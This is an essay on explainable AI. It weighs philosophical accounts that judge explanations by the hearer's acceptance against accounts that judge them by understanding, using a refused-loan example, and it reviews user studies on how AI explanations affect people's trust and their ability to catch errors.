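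The word "determine" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either to find out or to settle. If Besold and Uckelman mean that nobody else can find out whether a reason explains something to the recipient, there may still be a fact about whether it does, and she may get it wrong too. An acceptance-based account needs the stronger claim that her verdict settles the question, and none of the premises supports that.

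The four steps leave out the condition of approximate truth, which counts against the conclusion. Suppose the reason in the lender's letter is a missed payment that never happened. An employee who checks the formula can see that it doesn't use payment records. The reason isn't even approximately true, so by Besold and Uckelman's third condition it is not an explanation for the applicant, however satisfied she is. The employee has determined this on her behalf, so at most the steps show that nobody else can be sure that something *is* an explanation for her.

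Besold and Uckelman set aside the question of how much truth an explanation requires, but they could reply that it depends on the recipient's purpose. "We refuse everyone with high debts" is false of this lender, which approves such people if they live outside the flagged postcodes. It may still be accurate enough for an applicant who will never move. Her plans would then determine how much accuracy she needs, but the formula would still determine whether the statement is that accurate.

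That omission causes a problem when they discuss folk explanations of thunder, such as Zeus throwing a thunderbolt, Thor banging his hammer or the Chinese god Leigong beating a drum. They grant that in the right context these stories meet the first two conditions, since the hearer can consider whether to make a sacrifice to stop the thunder, but call them "not very good explanations" because they are so far from the truth. If approximate truth is a condition for being an explanation, the stories aren't explanations at all. If it only makes an explanation better or worse, the stories are explanations, and so is the missed payment cited by the lender, for an applicant who believes it.

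Besold and Uckelman don't choose between these readings. They say that even if anything could count as an explanation in some context, we could still tell good explanations from bad ones. Yet they also list sufficient truth as a necessary criterion for AI explanations.

The sacrifice also raises a doubt about their second condition. Someone who makes a sacrifice because of the story acts differently but isn't better informed, and the thunder will stop when the storm passes, with or without the sacrifice. If acting in a more informed way requires accurate information, the stories fail the second condition as well as the third. If the hearer only has to feel informed, the condition adds little to acceptance.

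### An explanation that doesn't help

Step 1 is the premise that something must be useful to be an explanation. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, gives a case that challenges it. A boy in kindergarten asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome, and the researcher hands him a scientific paper about chromosome 21. The paper is no use to the boy, so Besold and Uckelman would deny that it is an explanation for him. But one could equally say that the paper explains the condition and the boy can't follow it. If he kept the paper and read it at twenty, it would be more natural to say that he had finally understood the explanation than that the paper had become one.

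The word "cure" implies success, but "medicine" doesn't, because a medicine that doesn't work is still a medicine. "Explanation" seems closer to "medicine", since people often say things like "she explained it to me, but I didn't understand". If an answer doesn't help someone, it hasn't made the matter clear to her, but it may still be an explanation.

Besold and Uckelman's criteria for AI explanations make the problem worse by requiring an explanation to give the user the impression that her search for one has succeeded, which they call *epistemic satisfaction*. The explanation must also be communicatively effective, sufficiently accurate and sufficiently truthful. An applicant might be convinced that a lender refused her because she is a woman. If she hears a full account of how her debts and postcode led to the refusal, and understands it but doesn't believe it, her search continues. The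 account then fails to provide epistemic satisfaction, even though it is true.

Acceptance is therefore necessary on their view but not sufficient. A good account isn't an explanation if the applicant refuses to be satisfied with it, and a false one isn't an explanation even if she accepts it. They also remark that people are good at rationalising their own decisions after the fact, and that we don't generally count these rationalisations as adequate explanations. Listeners often accept them, so this remark also fits badly with the view that acceptance alone makes something an explanation.

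### The hearer's response in dialogue theories

Some theorists analyse explanation as a kind of conversation and judge it by its effect on the person who asked. Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding. In his example, Arlene explains the office photocopier to Bob, who is new. Bob knows how photocopiers work in general, but not how to make this one produce two-sided copies from one-sided originals. Arlene must know something that Bob doesn't, and must have a fair idea of what he already understands. She succeeds only if Bob understands each premise and inference she offers, and through them comes to understand what he asked about. If only some of these conditions hold, she has made an *explanation attempt*. It is better to call the paper on chromosome 21 an explanation attempt than to say that it isn't an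 explanation.

Walton requires the hearer to understand what he previously didn't. Feeling sure that he understands isn't enough, because Walton warns that such confidence is often misleading. However, Walton represents a person's understanding by a set of *commitments*, the statements that the person has gone on record as accepting in the conversation. He prefers commitments to beliefs because they are public, which helps answer the claim that a hearer's state of mind is private. But using commitments brings the test back towards acceptance. Bob can agree with everything Arlene tells him and still produce a stack of one-sided copies. Walton also doesn't explicitly require Arlene's premises to be true, although he assumes that the two are cooperating and that she is better informed.

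*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) turns Walton's approach into exact rules that a computer could follow. The system keeps a list of statements that the recipient doesn't yet understand. A statement goes on the list when she asks for an explanation of it and comes off when she declares that she understands it. The explanation has succeeded if the list is empty, so the only response required from her is to declare that she understands.

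In the loan case, the applicant asks why the lender refused her, and the refusal goes on the list of things to be explained. The lender mentions her debts, she says she understands, and the list is empty. The list would also be empty if the lender had invented a missed payment and she had believed it. The rules block circular explanations and record the explainer's claims, which helps to expose contradictions, but they don't require anyone to check those claims against the lender's formula.

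Arioua and Croitoru concede that an empty list doesn't prove understanding, and mention that Walton's later system examines the recipient instead. They assume a prudent recipient who declares understanding only when she is sure, and under their rules she can't take the declaration back. The applicant could not withdraw hers even if she later learned that her cousin had got a loan despite equally high debts. Arioua and Croitoru recognise that people can have an illusion of understanding, but leave such cases out to keep their system simple.

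Psychologists have found that this illusion is common. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, for facts, procedures and film plots, so people seem to be especially bad at judging whether they know how something works.

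Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found a similar fall when they asked people to explain how political policies would work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated parts of that study and also found that explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but they did not confirm that it made their political views more moderate. None of these experiments involved AI, but they give a reason to doubt the applicant's declaration, because she has heard a short causal story and nobody has asked her to work anything out from it.

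### The hypnotised doctors

Kim raises a more basic objection to any theory that judges an explanation by its usefulness to an audience. A wildly inaccurate or deceptive explanation can be useful, depending on the goal. If the aim is for more cancer doctors to trust an AI system's diagnoses, he asks, why not give them a hypnotising explanation? The doctors would accept it, so it would count as an explanation on a purely acceptance-based account.

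A defender of that account might say that only acceptance without manipulation counts. She would then have to distinguish manipulation from legitimate ways of convincing people. The obvious test is whether a method tends to convince people of what is true, and the recipient doesn't decide that. The restriction also wouldn't exclude enough, because an applicant who trusts her bank will believe in the missed payment without being hypnotized.

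The defender could instead accept the result and say that the hypnotised doctors do have an explanation. This is consistent, but explanations would then be much less useful to the doctors, who presumably also want to notice when a diagnosis is wrong. Besold and Uckelman can avoid the objection by pointing out that what the hypnotist says may be far from the truth, but they would then be relying on the one condition that doesn't depend on the recipient's state of mind.

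Kim doesn't want to return to theories that leave the audience out, because he sees no point in explainable AI that its users can't understand. He replaces acceptance with understanding. In what he calls the *grasp-ability test*, an explanation is good to the extent that it enables its audience to understand that "x because y". A person understands this to the extent that she meets three conditions:

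- **Counterfactual condition.** She can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different.
- **Moderate accuracy.** The statements or pictures that make up the explanation are reasonably accurate, though they needn't be strictly true.
- **No luck.** Her correct answers don't come from guessing.

Kim illustrates the first condition with a climate scientist who tells her young son that the earth has warmed because of greenhouse gases. The boy can repeat this, and if his mother asks whether he understands, he may say yes and call the explanation good. Kim considers that answer too subjective. His mother should instead ask what would have happened if the gases hadn't increased, a question he can answer reliably only if he has some idea of how they trap heat.

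The test measures how good an explanation is, so it doesn't settle whether a very bad one is an explanation at all. Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field.

### Testing the refused applicant

The applicant has all three features and has accepted the lender's true statement that her debts are too high. If she infers that the lender approves people with low debts and refuses people with high ones, Kim's questions would be as follows.

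| What if she had ... | Her answer | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| low debts | approve | 0.15, approve |
| a long job history | refuse | 0.85, refuse |
| an unflagged postcode | refuse | 0.35, approve |
| an unflagged postcode and a long job history | refuse | 0.25, approve |

She is wrong about the effect of moving house. The explanation meets the accuracy condition because high debt was a reason for the refusal. She fails the counterfactual condition only on questions where her debts stay the same and her address changes.

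The no-luck condition matters a good deal here because the number of correct answers is, by itself, a poor measure of understanding. Besides her own, there are seven possible combinations of the three features, and she predicts the decision correctly for five. Someone who had never seen the letter and always answered "approve" would get six right, because the lender refuses only one of the seven. Kim recommends asking several questions, or variations on the same one, and checking that the answers are consistently right. The person who always says "approve" would get the question about a long job history wrong. An applicant who thought her address alone had determined the decision would be right about moving, but would wrongly expect a refusal if she paid off her debts and stayed where she was.

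A harder problem is who chooses the questions. Kim counts only those that are relevant in the context. If the lender asks the applicant only about debts and job history, she answers everything correctly. Those questions might be a fair test if she only wants to know how to get a loan without moving, but not if she is deciding whether to complain about how the lender treats her neighbourhood. A lender that set its own questions would have an incentive to leave out the awkward ones.

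Now suppose the letter says the lender refuses people who have high debts and live in certain postcodes, including hers. If she understands this, she can answer all seven questions correctly. She may also be angrier than before and think the letter is a disgrace.

Kim's lending example has a similar outcome. A bank turns down a Black applicant for a mortgage, and he suspects discrimination. The bank then submits ten equally good fake applications to its AI system, five from white applicants and five from Black ones. The system accepts all five white applicants and two of the Black ones. The bank finds that the system has linked African American names to poor areas, and poverty to the rate of repayment. By Kim's test, this is a good explanation if the applicant can now tell that a whiter-sounding name would have improved his chances. But the explanation also supports his complaint, and he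 has no reason to be satisfied with it. People can understand a decision and still object to it, or accept an explanation without understanding the decision.

### Understanding as successful use

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also recommends aiming at understanding, but for a different reason. Explanations in the traditional sense have to be true, and he thinks nobody can give true explanations of the decisions of very opaque models. But people can learn from representations that aren't strictly true. A subway map, for example, is easier to use because it distorts the distances between stations and the position of the tunnels, though it must still show the right lines, stations and connections.

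Páez rejects a purely subjective notion of explanation, on which anything that satisfies people would do. He warns that simplified models can give "false assurances of comprehensibility", and he thinks a surrogate model should be as faithful as possible to the original and open about its limits. The surrogate 0.15 + 0.8D matches the invented lender's scores for people with the applicant's postcode and job history. If the lender gave the applicant this surrogate with a note that it applies only to such people, she would at least know not to use it to predict the effect of moving.

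In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez treats understanding as success in using a system. People show that they understand something when they can predict what it will do, repair it, improve it, profit from it or game it. He follows the philosopher Petri Ylikoski in judging understanding by performance instead of guessing at what is in someone's head. Other people can observe performance, so they can check whether someone understands.

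On this account, how well someone understands depends on what she is trying to do, and Páez accepts that there is no single benchmark. The applicant has used the lender's sentence successfully if she pays off her debts and gets the loan, but the same sentence has misled her if she turns down a flat in another part of town because she thinks that moving wouldn't help.

It is less clear whether good performance is enough. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that a clerk reads every application and turns down people in debt from certain postcodes. There is no clerk, but the applicant would still answer every question about the decision correctly and might not discover the mistake. Kim's accuracy condition excludes this story, but a test of the applicant's predictions alone does not.

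Someone who had memorised the lender's eight decisions would also predict them perfectly without knowing how the formula produces them. In his earlier paper, Páez denied that changing a model's inputs and watching its outputs gives people a genuine ability to reason about what would have happened, because they don't know how the model works. His later emphasis on performance seems less strict. The difference may matter less for a realistic model, because nobody can memorise the results for every combination of hundreds of features. Consistent success on new cases is therefore good evidence that a person has grasped something about how the features combine.

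### Putting someone in a position to understand

All these tests depend on some change in the recipient. But an explainer can do everything right and still fail because nobody was listening. Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, therefore proposes the rule that one must explain something only if one puts the audience in a position to understand it. In his example, a biology teacher's pupils are all secretly wearing headphones. They learn nothing, yet the teacher may have put them in a good position to understand.

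Gaszczyk's rule doesn't require the recipient to respond. A lender that writes a clear letter about both debts and postcode has followed it, even if the applicant throws the letter away or insists the real reason was her sex. Sending only the formula to someone who can't read algebra would break the rule.

An explanation that breaks the rule is bad, but it is still an explanation and people can criticise it as one, just as a false assertion is still an assertion. This gives a clearer answer about thunder than Besold and Uckelman's. A person who tells the story of Zeus to explain thunder has given an explanation, but a bad one, because it doesn't help anyone understand thunder.

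In one of Gaszczyk's examples, a teacher tells primary school pupils that humans descended from apes, knowing that the two share a common ancestor. Gaszczyk considers this a proper explanation because it gives the pupils some real understanding of evolution and prepares them for a more accurate version. "Humans descended from frogs" is also false, but it would give them less understanding and lead to worse predictions. So a simplification is acceptable to the extent that it helps its audience get other things right. The rule "we refuse everyone with high debts" is a reasonably good simplification by this measure if the applicant asks about her debts, but a bad one if she asks about her address.

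Kim, Páez and Gaszczyk all leave the recipient an important role. Her purposes help determine which questions matter, and her background knowledge affects which explanations she can follow. But when the test is understanding rather than acceptance, she can be mistaken. If she says that moving house would make no difference, but the formula gives 0.35 and an approval, she is wrong even if she is content with what the lender told her. An explanation that reliably leads her to the right answers has to contain accurate information about the model, so understanding requires some of the fidelity that acceptance did not. This fidelity is needed only for the questions she has reason to ask, which may be far fewer than the formula could be used to answer. She also depends on the lender, because she can't check her answers without access to the formula.

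## Experiments on which AI explanations people accept

Researchers can test what leads people to accept an explanation, whether or not acceptance is what makes it an explanation. An early study suggested that people sometimes accept a reason that has no content.

### Empty reasons

Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) studied people about to use a copying machine at a university in New York. An experimenter asked to go first, giving either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies", which is why anyone uses a copying machine). When the experimenter had only a few pages, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real reason and 93% when given the empty one. When the favour was larger, the figures were 24%, 42% and 24%.

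So the empty reason worked only when agreeing was a very small inconvenience. A refused loan matters much more to an applicant, who might not be content with "because you did not meet our criteria". Langer and her colleagues also measured whether people stepped aside, not what they thought of the reason. They suspected that people had barely listened to it, and if so, it is doubtful that anyone accepted an explanation.

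Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) had thirty people use a prototype app that recommended meals with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Empty explanations led to about as much trust as real ones. But with around ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### What the experiments measure

Experiments measure four ways in which someone like the refused applicant might respond well to the lender's letter, and the results often differ. She might like the letter because she finds it clear or helpful. She might trust the lender's system more. She might act on the decision, for example by paying off her debts instead of appealing. She might also get better at catching errors, and notice that the lender has counted a debt she has already repaid.

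Liking is the closest measure of acceptance because recipients are judging the explanation itself. Trust concerns the system, and people can follow advice for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) discusses an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People's decisions improved because the AI was much better at the task than they were. Such results are easy to misread, so researchers often report responses to right and wrong answers separately. In the 2020 paper's own experiment, explanations of individual predictions improved neither people's accuracy nor their sense of when to trust the AI.

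### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

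One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's *reasoning trace*, the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Found it helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
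|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and the summary slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

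The study's main measure is *false trust*, the share of the answers people judged to be right that were wrong. It was 47.3% among people who saw no explanation, 43.9% among those who saw a one-sided argument, and 40.9% among those who saw arguments on both sides. People who saw the one-sided argument accepted more of the wrong answers than people who saw no explanation (58.0% against 54.2%), but each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance.

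The results also depended on how well participants knew the problem.

| Participant's view of the problem | Answer only | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who needed help judged the AI's answer correctly more often after hearing arguments on both sides than after hearing one side, but people who said they knew the answer did so less often. The case against a right answer may have made some of them doubt what they knew, but few participants are likely to have known the answers, so this result may not be reliable. False trust was lower with both sides than with one at every level of familiarity. The gap was widest among people who could not solve the problem, with false trust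 of 45.9% for both sides and 53.6% for one. Even in this group, the reasoning trace did slightly better than arguments on both sides, with 58.9% of judgements correct and false trust of 43.9%.

The helpfulness ratings are more relevant to acceptance. Participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They were most satisfied with the one-sided arguments, which V3 wrote afterwards. V3 had no part in producing the answer, so its arguments are not a record of how the answer was reached. Participants were least satisfied with the trace, which came from the model that gave the answer, though it may not faithfully record what that model computed.

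People who found a trace unhelpful judged the answer correctly more often than people who found it helpful (66.7% compared with 55.8%). They also accepted the answer less often (35.6% compared with 86.7%). This doesn't show that disliking an explanation improves judgment, because most of the answers behind the unhelpful traces were wrong. The participants may have noticed something wrong with the reasoning. When people saw arguments on both sides, those who found them helpful judged correctly more often than those who didn't (64.0% compared with 50.9%).

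### Visual and verbal problems

The same kind of explanation may help with one task and not with another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which university students were paid for each correct answer.

In one experiment, explanations of an AI's answers made students more confident but not more accurate. The 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing picture in a grid. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's output. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed after they saw the answer, from 3.66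 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten puzzles each. Students without AI solved 24.6% of them. The rest saw AI answers, six in ten of which were right, and solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between the kinds of explanation. Students who saw written explanations rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer.

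With 20 students in each group and four wrong answers per student, that is 13 cases out of 80 compared with 30. The test across all the groups with AI help narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = .055). The difference could also have another cause, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answers with written explanations, while a specialised puzzle-solving network gave those with probabilities. The two models may have made different kinds of mistakes, and some kinds may be easier to spot.

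The written explanations did best on verbal problems. Eighty students answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
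| With an expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI would have done alone. They also gave those explanations the highest ratings for clarity and for how well they understood them. So people can both like an explanation and benefit from it, although these students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

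Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal problem because both are in words, while a student with a picture puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the models used, the quality of the explanations, and the usefulness of the probabilities. On the law school questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

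### Preferred formats

People may also prefer reasoning formats that make the reasoning harder to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the language model GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. All the original reasoning led to the right answer, but the researchers planted one error in some examples. The three most popular formats were a plain chain of thought, which works through the problem step by step; Plan-and-Solve, which states a plan and then carries it out; and Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into smaller questions.

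| Format | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | Reported an error where there was none | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |

Lim and colleagues emphasise that the format people preferred was not the one that best helped them check the reasoning. Plan-and-Solve was the favourite, yet people who used it missed more than 40% of the planted errors. But only two more people preferred it to the plain format, 13 of the 50 participants (26%) compared with 11 (22%). Least-to-Most was as popular as the plain format and almost as good for finding errors. When participants rated each format separately, they found the plain one easiest to understand and were most willing to rely on it, and it was also the best for finding errors.

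There is slightly better evidence that people misjudge what helps them. When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, 16 of the 50 participants chose Least-to-Most, more than chose any other format, although it led to the highest rate of false alarms. That rate is also uncertain, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. The gap between 20.8% and 7.7% represents only a few people.

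### Unfavourable decisions

The participants in these experiments judged answers to puzzles. People may respond differently to a decision about themselves, especially an unwelcome one. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI.

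On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling of being treated with respect.

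Respect matters, but a court can show it even with an explanation that is wrong. Whether fewer appeals would be an improvement also depends on whether the rulings are sound. People quoted in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a workshop study of attitudes to AI decisions, recognised that an explanation could either help someone appeal or discourage them from doing so. One said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that someone who gets an explanation might realise there is no reason to appeal.

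In the loan case, a letter that mentioned the applicant's postcode as well as her debts might make her more likely to appeal, even if she thought it was a better explanation. Explanations written to mislead can keep people's trust in wrong answers high.

### Explanations that did not increase trust or compliance

Other experiments found that explanations had little effect on what people did, or even made them more doubtful. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. The tool suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Each participant saw six suggestions with brief explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

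The staff generally spoke well of the explanations. But they accepted an average of 4.50 out of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without (p = .729), and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed. Questionnaires about trust and ease of use showed no significant difference. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and such short explanations may have added little to what experienced planners could already see.

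The participants wore eye-tracking glasses. With explanations, they typically spent 23.7% of their time looking at the suggestions instead of 18.8%, and 63.5% looking at the shift plan instead of 71.2%. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations may have reduced the need to check the plan. The staff may also have checked less than they should have, but the study did not score whether their decisions about the suggestions were right.

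The same tool could show how uncertain its forecasts were. Showing this uncertainty lowered the staff's average confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, and many of them misread the display. Information about a system's limits can therefore make people less comfortable without making them better informed.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared longer and shorter explanations of software agents' actions. These agents choose actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences, so a program can derive explanations directly from their plans. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is away. Someone who asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's needs only two of them, that it had its own card and that it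 prefers to use that one. This fits van Fraassen's view that the contrast class determines which reasons are relevant.

Winikoff divided participants into groups that saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. He analysed 104 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

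People trusted both the pancake robot and the drone significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Median trust out of five was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. People who saw no explanation also tended to trust the systems more than people who saw full explanations, but not significantly. However, in two of the six scenarios, people who saw full explanations were significantly less likely than those who saw none to think the agent had done the right thing.

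Those were the third and fourth scenarios, and in both, participants said they preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. So people can prefer an explanation that makes them more doubtful about the system. In the third scenario, the contrastive explanation compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests that participants may have disliked it because it explained why the robot didn't toss the pancake, which they had never expected it to do.

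The full explanation gave more of the agent's reasons than the contrastive one, and both came from the agent's actual plans. The full explanation led to less trust, but that doesn't make it worse, because someone who learns all of an agent's reasons may find one she disagrees with.

### How the results bear on the philosophical claim

Experiments can't refute a purely acceptance-based account by showing that people are satisfied with poor explanations, because the account counts those as explanations too. But they can show what its defenders would have to accept. Given the study by Palod and colleagues, defenders would have to say that V3's arguments gave more of their readers an explanation of how R1 reached its answers than R1's own traces did, even though V3 had no part in reaching them. This case is similar to Kim's example of the hypnotised doctors, but milder and more realistic.

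This objection applies less to Besold and Uckelman, because they also require an explanation to help the hearer act in a more informed way. Experiments on catching errors test that requirement fairly directly. The students working on the visual puzzles became more confident after an explanation but no more accurate, so the explanation seems to have satisfied them without helping them act. On the law school questions, the AI's explanations both satisfied people and helped them act.

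Results on whether people trust an AI or follow its advice have less bearing on either view. A ward manager can fully accept that a change would reduce overstaffing and still reject the change because she knows the nurse has asked for that shift. The applicant can find a letter about her debts and postcode an entirely satisfactory explanation and trust the lender less because of it.

Helping people catch errors also does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Participants who saw arguments for and against R1's answers accepted fewer wrong answers, but V3 wrote the arguments on both sides. The arguments helped people judge whether an answer was right without telling them why R1 gave it.

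### Acceptance after reflection

A defender of acceptance may object that these experiments mostly record first impressions, while by acceptance she may mean the verdict people would reach after thinking the explanation over. Langer's results give this objection some support, since the empty reason stopped working once people had more to lose and presumably paid more attention.

Several experiments have tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which are meant to make people think before they rely on an AI. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked some people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, and made others wait for its advice or ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for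 Execution Plans* (2026) tested such measures on people writing with AI help, with errors planted in some of the AI's plans and drafts. Participants generally judged the flawed work less accurately than the sound work.

In the visual puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students also had to commit to an answer before they saw any AI output. The explanation still raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Thinking about the problem first was evidently not enough for them to recognize an unhelpful explanation.

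All of these experiments test whether reflection improves people's judgement of an AI's output, but the defender's claim is about their judgement of the explanation. A direct test would ask people how satisfied they were with an explanation, have them work out what it implied for new cases, and then ask them again. Rozenblit and Keil came close to this in their experiments on zips and flush toilets, but they asked people to rate their own understanding rather than an explanation someone had given them.

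In the loan case, the applicant might, on reflection, wonder whether everyone with high debts gets the same answer, and ask the lender. But she could think about the sentence "your debts are too high" at length without discovering that the model uses postcodes. The defender could require her to reflect with the lender's formula in front of her, but then she would be checking the letter for accuracy and omissions.

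## What it means for an explanation to be complete

An applicant can't check the lender's letter for omissions without knowing what a complete letter would contain. Researchers use "complete" to describe at least four things: the full chain of causes behind an event, an accurate description of how a system operates, a set of numbers that add up to the output, and an account of every way the output could have been different. An explanation can be complete in one sense but omit something important in another.

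### The whole causal story

In the widest sense, a complete explanation would be Railton's ideal explanatory text, which contains everything relevant to the event. An actual explanation conveys only some of that information, so it can be more or less complete but never fully complete.

For the refused loan, the text would include the formula and the applicant's three features, as well as how she got into debt, why the lender flagged her postcode, and why someone set the joint effect of debt and postcode at 0.6. Those facts have causes too, so the text could continue indefinitely. But the formula and the three features determine the score, so the part about the model can be finished. If the question is only about the model, someone can therefore explain an AI output completely in a way that is rarely possible for a war or an illness.

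What belongs in a complete explanation depends on what happened, not on what people find plausible. In *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*, Railton imagines an office building whose lights and air conditioning stop at the same moment. A single power failure is a far more plausible explanation than the separate failure of every lamp and motor. But if they did fail separately, the power failure is not the better explanation, even though almost everyone would accept it.

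### An accurate description of the system

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin and colleagues define completeness as accurately describing how a system works. They add that an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This definition combines accuracy and coverage. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for assessing explanation methods, separates the two as soundness and completeness, and treats both as measures of fidelity. It suggests measuring completeness by the share of all cases an explanation applies to.

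The difference shows up in three things the lender might tell people about its decisions.

| Explanation | Applicants it applies to | Decisions it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| We refuse people with high debts and approve everyone else | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| In flagged postcodes, we refuse people with high debts and approve everyone else | 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| We refuse people who have high debts and live in a flagged postcode, and approve everyone else | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

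The last explanation covers everything about the lender's decisions in a single sentence. It is incomplete as an explanation of the scores, because it doesn't mention that a short job history adds 0.1. Whether an explanation is complete therefore depends on whether it is meant to explain the decision or the score.

Explanations of a large image classifier have to trade detail against readability, but this lender's explanations don't. Gilpin and colleagues would judge a method by how it performs across that trade-off, not at one point on it. They also consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand the description's limitations, and worse to design it to hide something undesirable. A lender would be doing this if it wrote "your debts are too high" to hide the role of the postcode.

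Afroogh and colleagues argue that no black-box model can always have explanations with perfect fidelity and completeness, because such explanations would equal the model, and it would no longer be a black box. The last step doesn't follow, because a model can remain a black box even when an explanation equals it. Several companies publish all the parameters of their language models, which gives the public a perfect description of each model in Gilpin's sense but doesn't make the models any easier to understand.

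### Numbers that add up

In work on feature attribution, completeness is a rule of arithmetic. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, presented a method called integrated gradients, and proved that the contributions it assigns to the features always satisfy

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x is the input, x′ is a *baseline* for comparison (for a picture, often a completely black image), and each a is the contribution of one feature. Economists who study how to share the cost of a joint project call the same rule "efficiency" (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). SHAP also follows this rule, which still guides the design of new methods, such as the one in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025).

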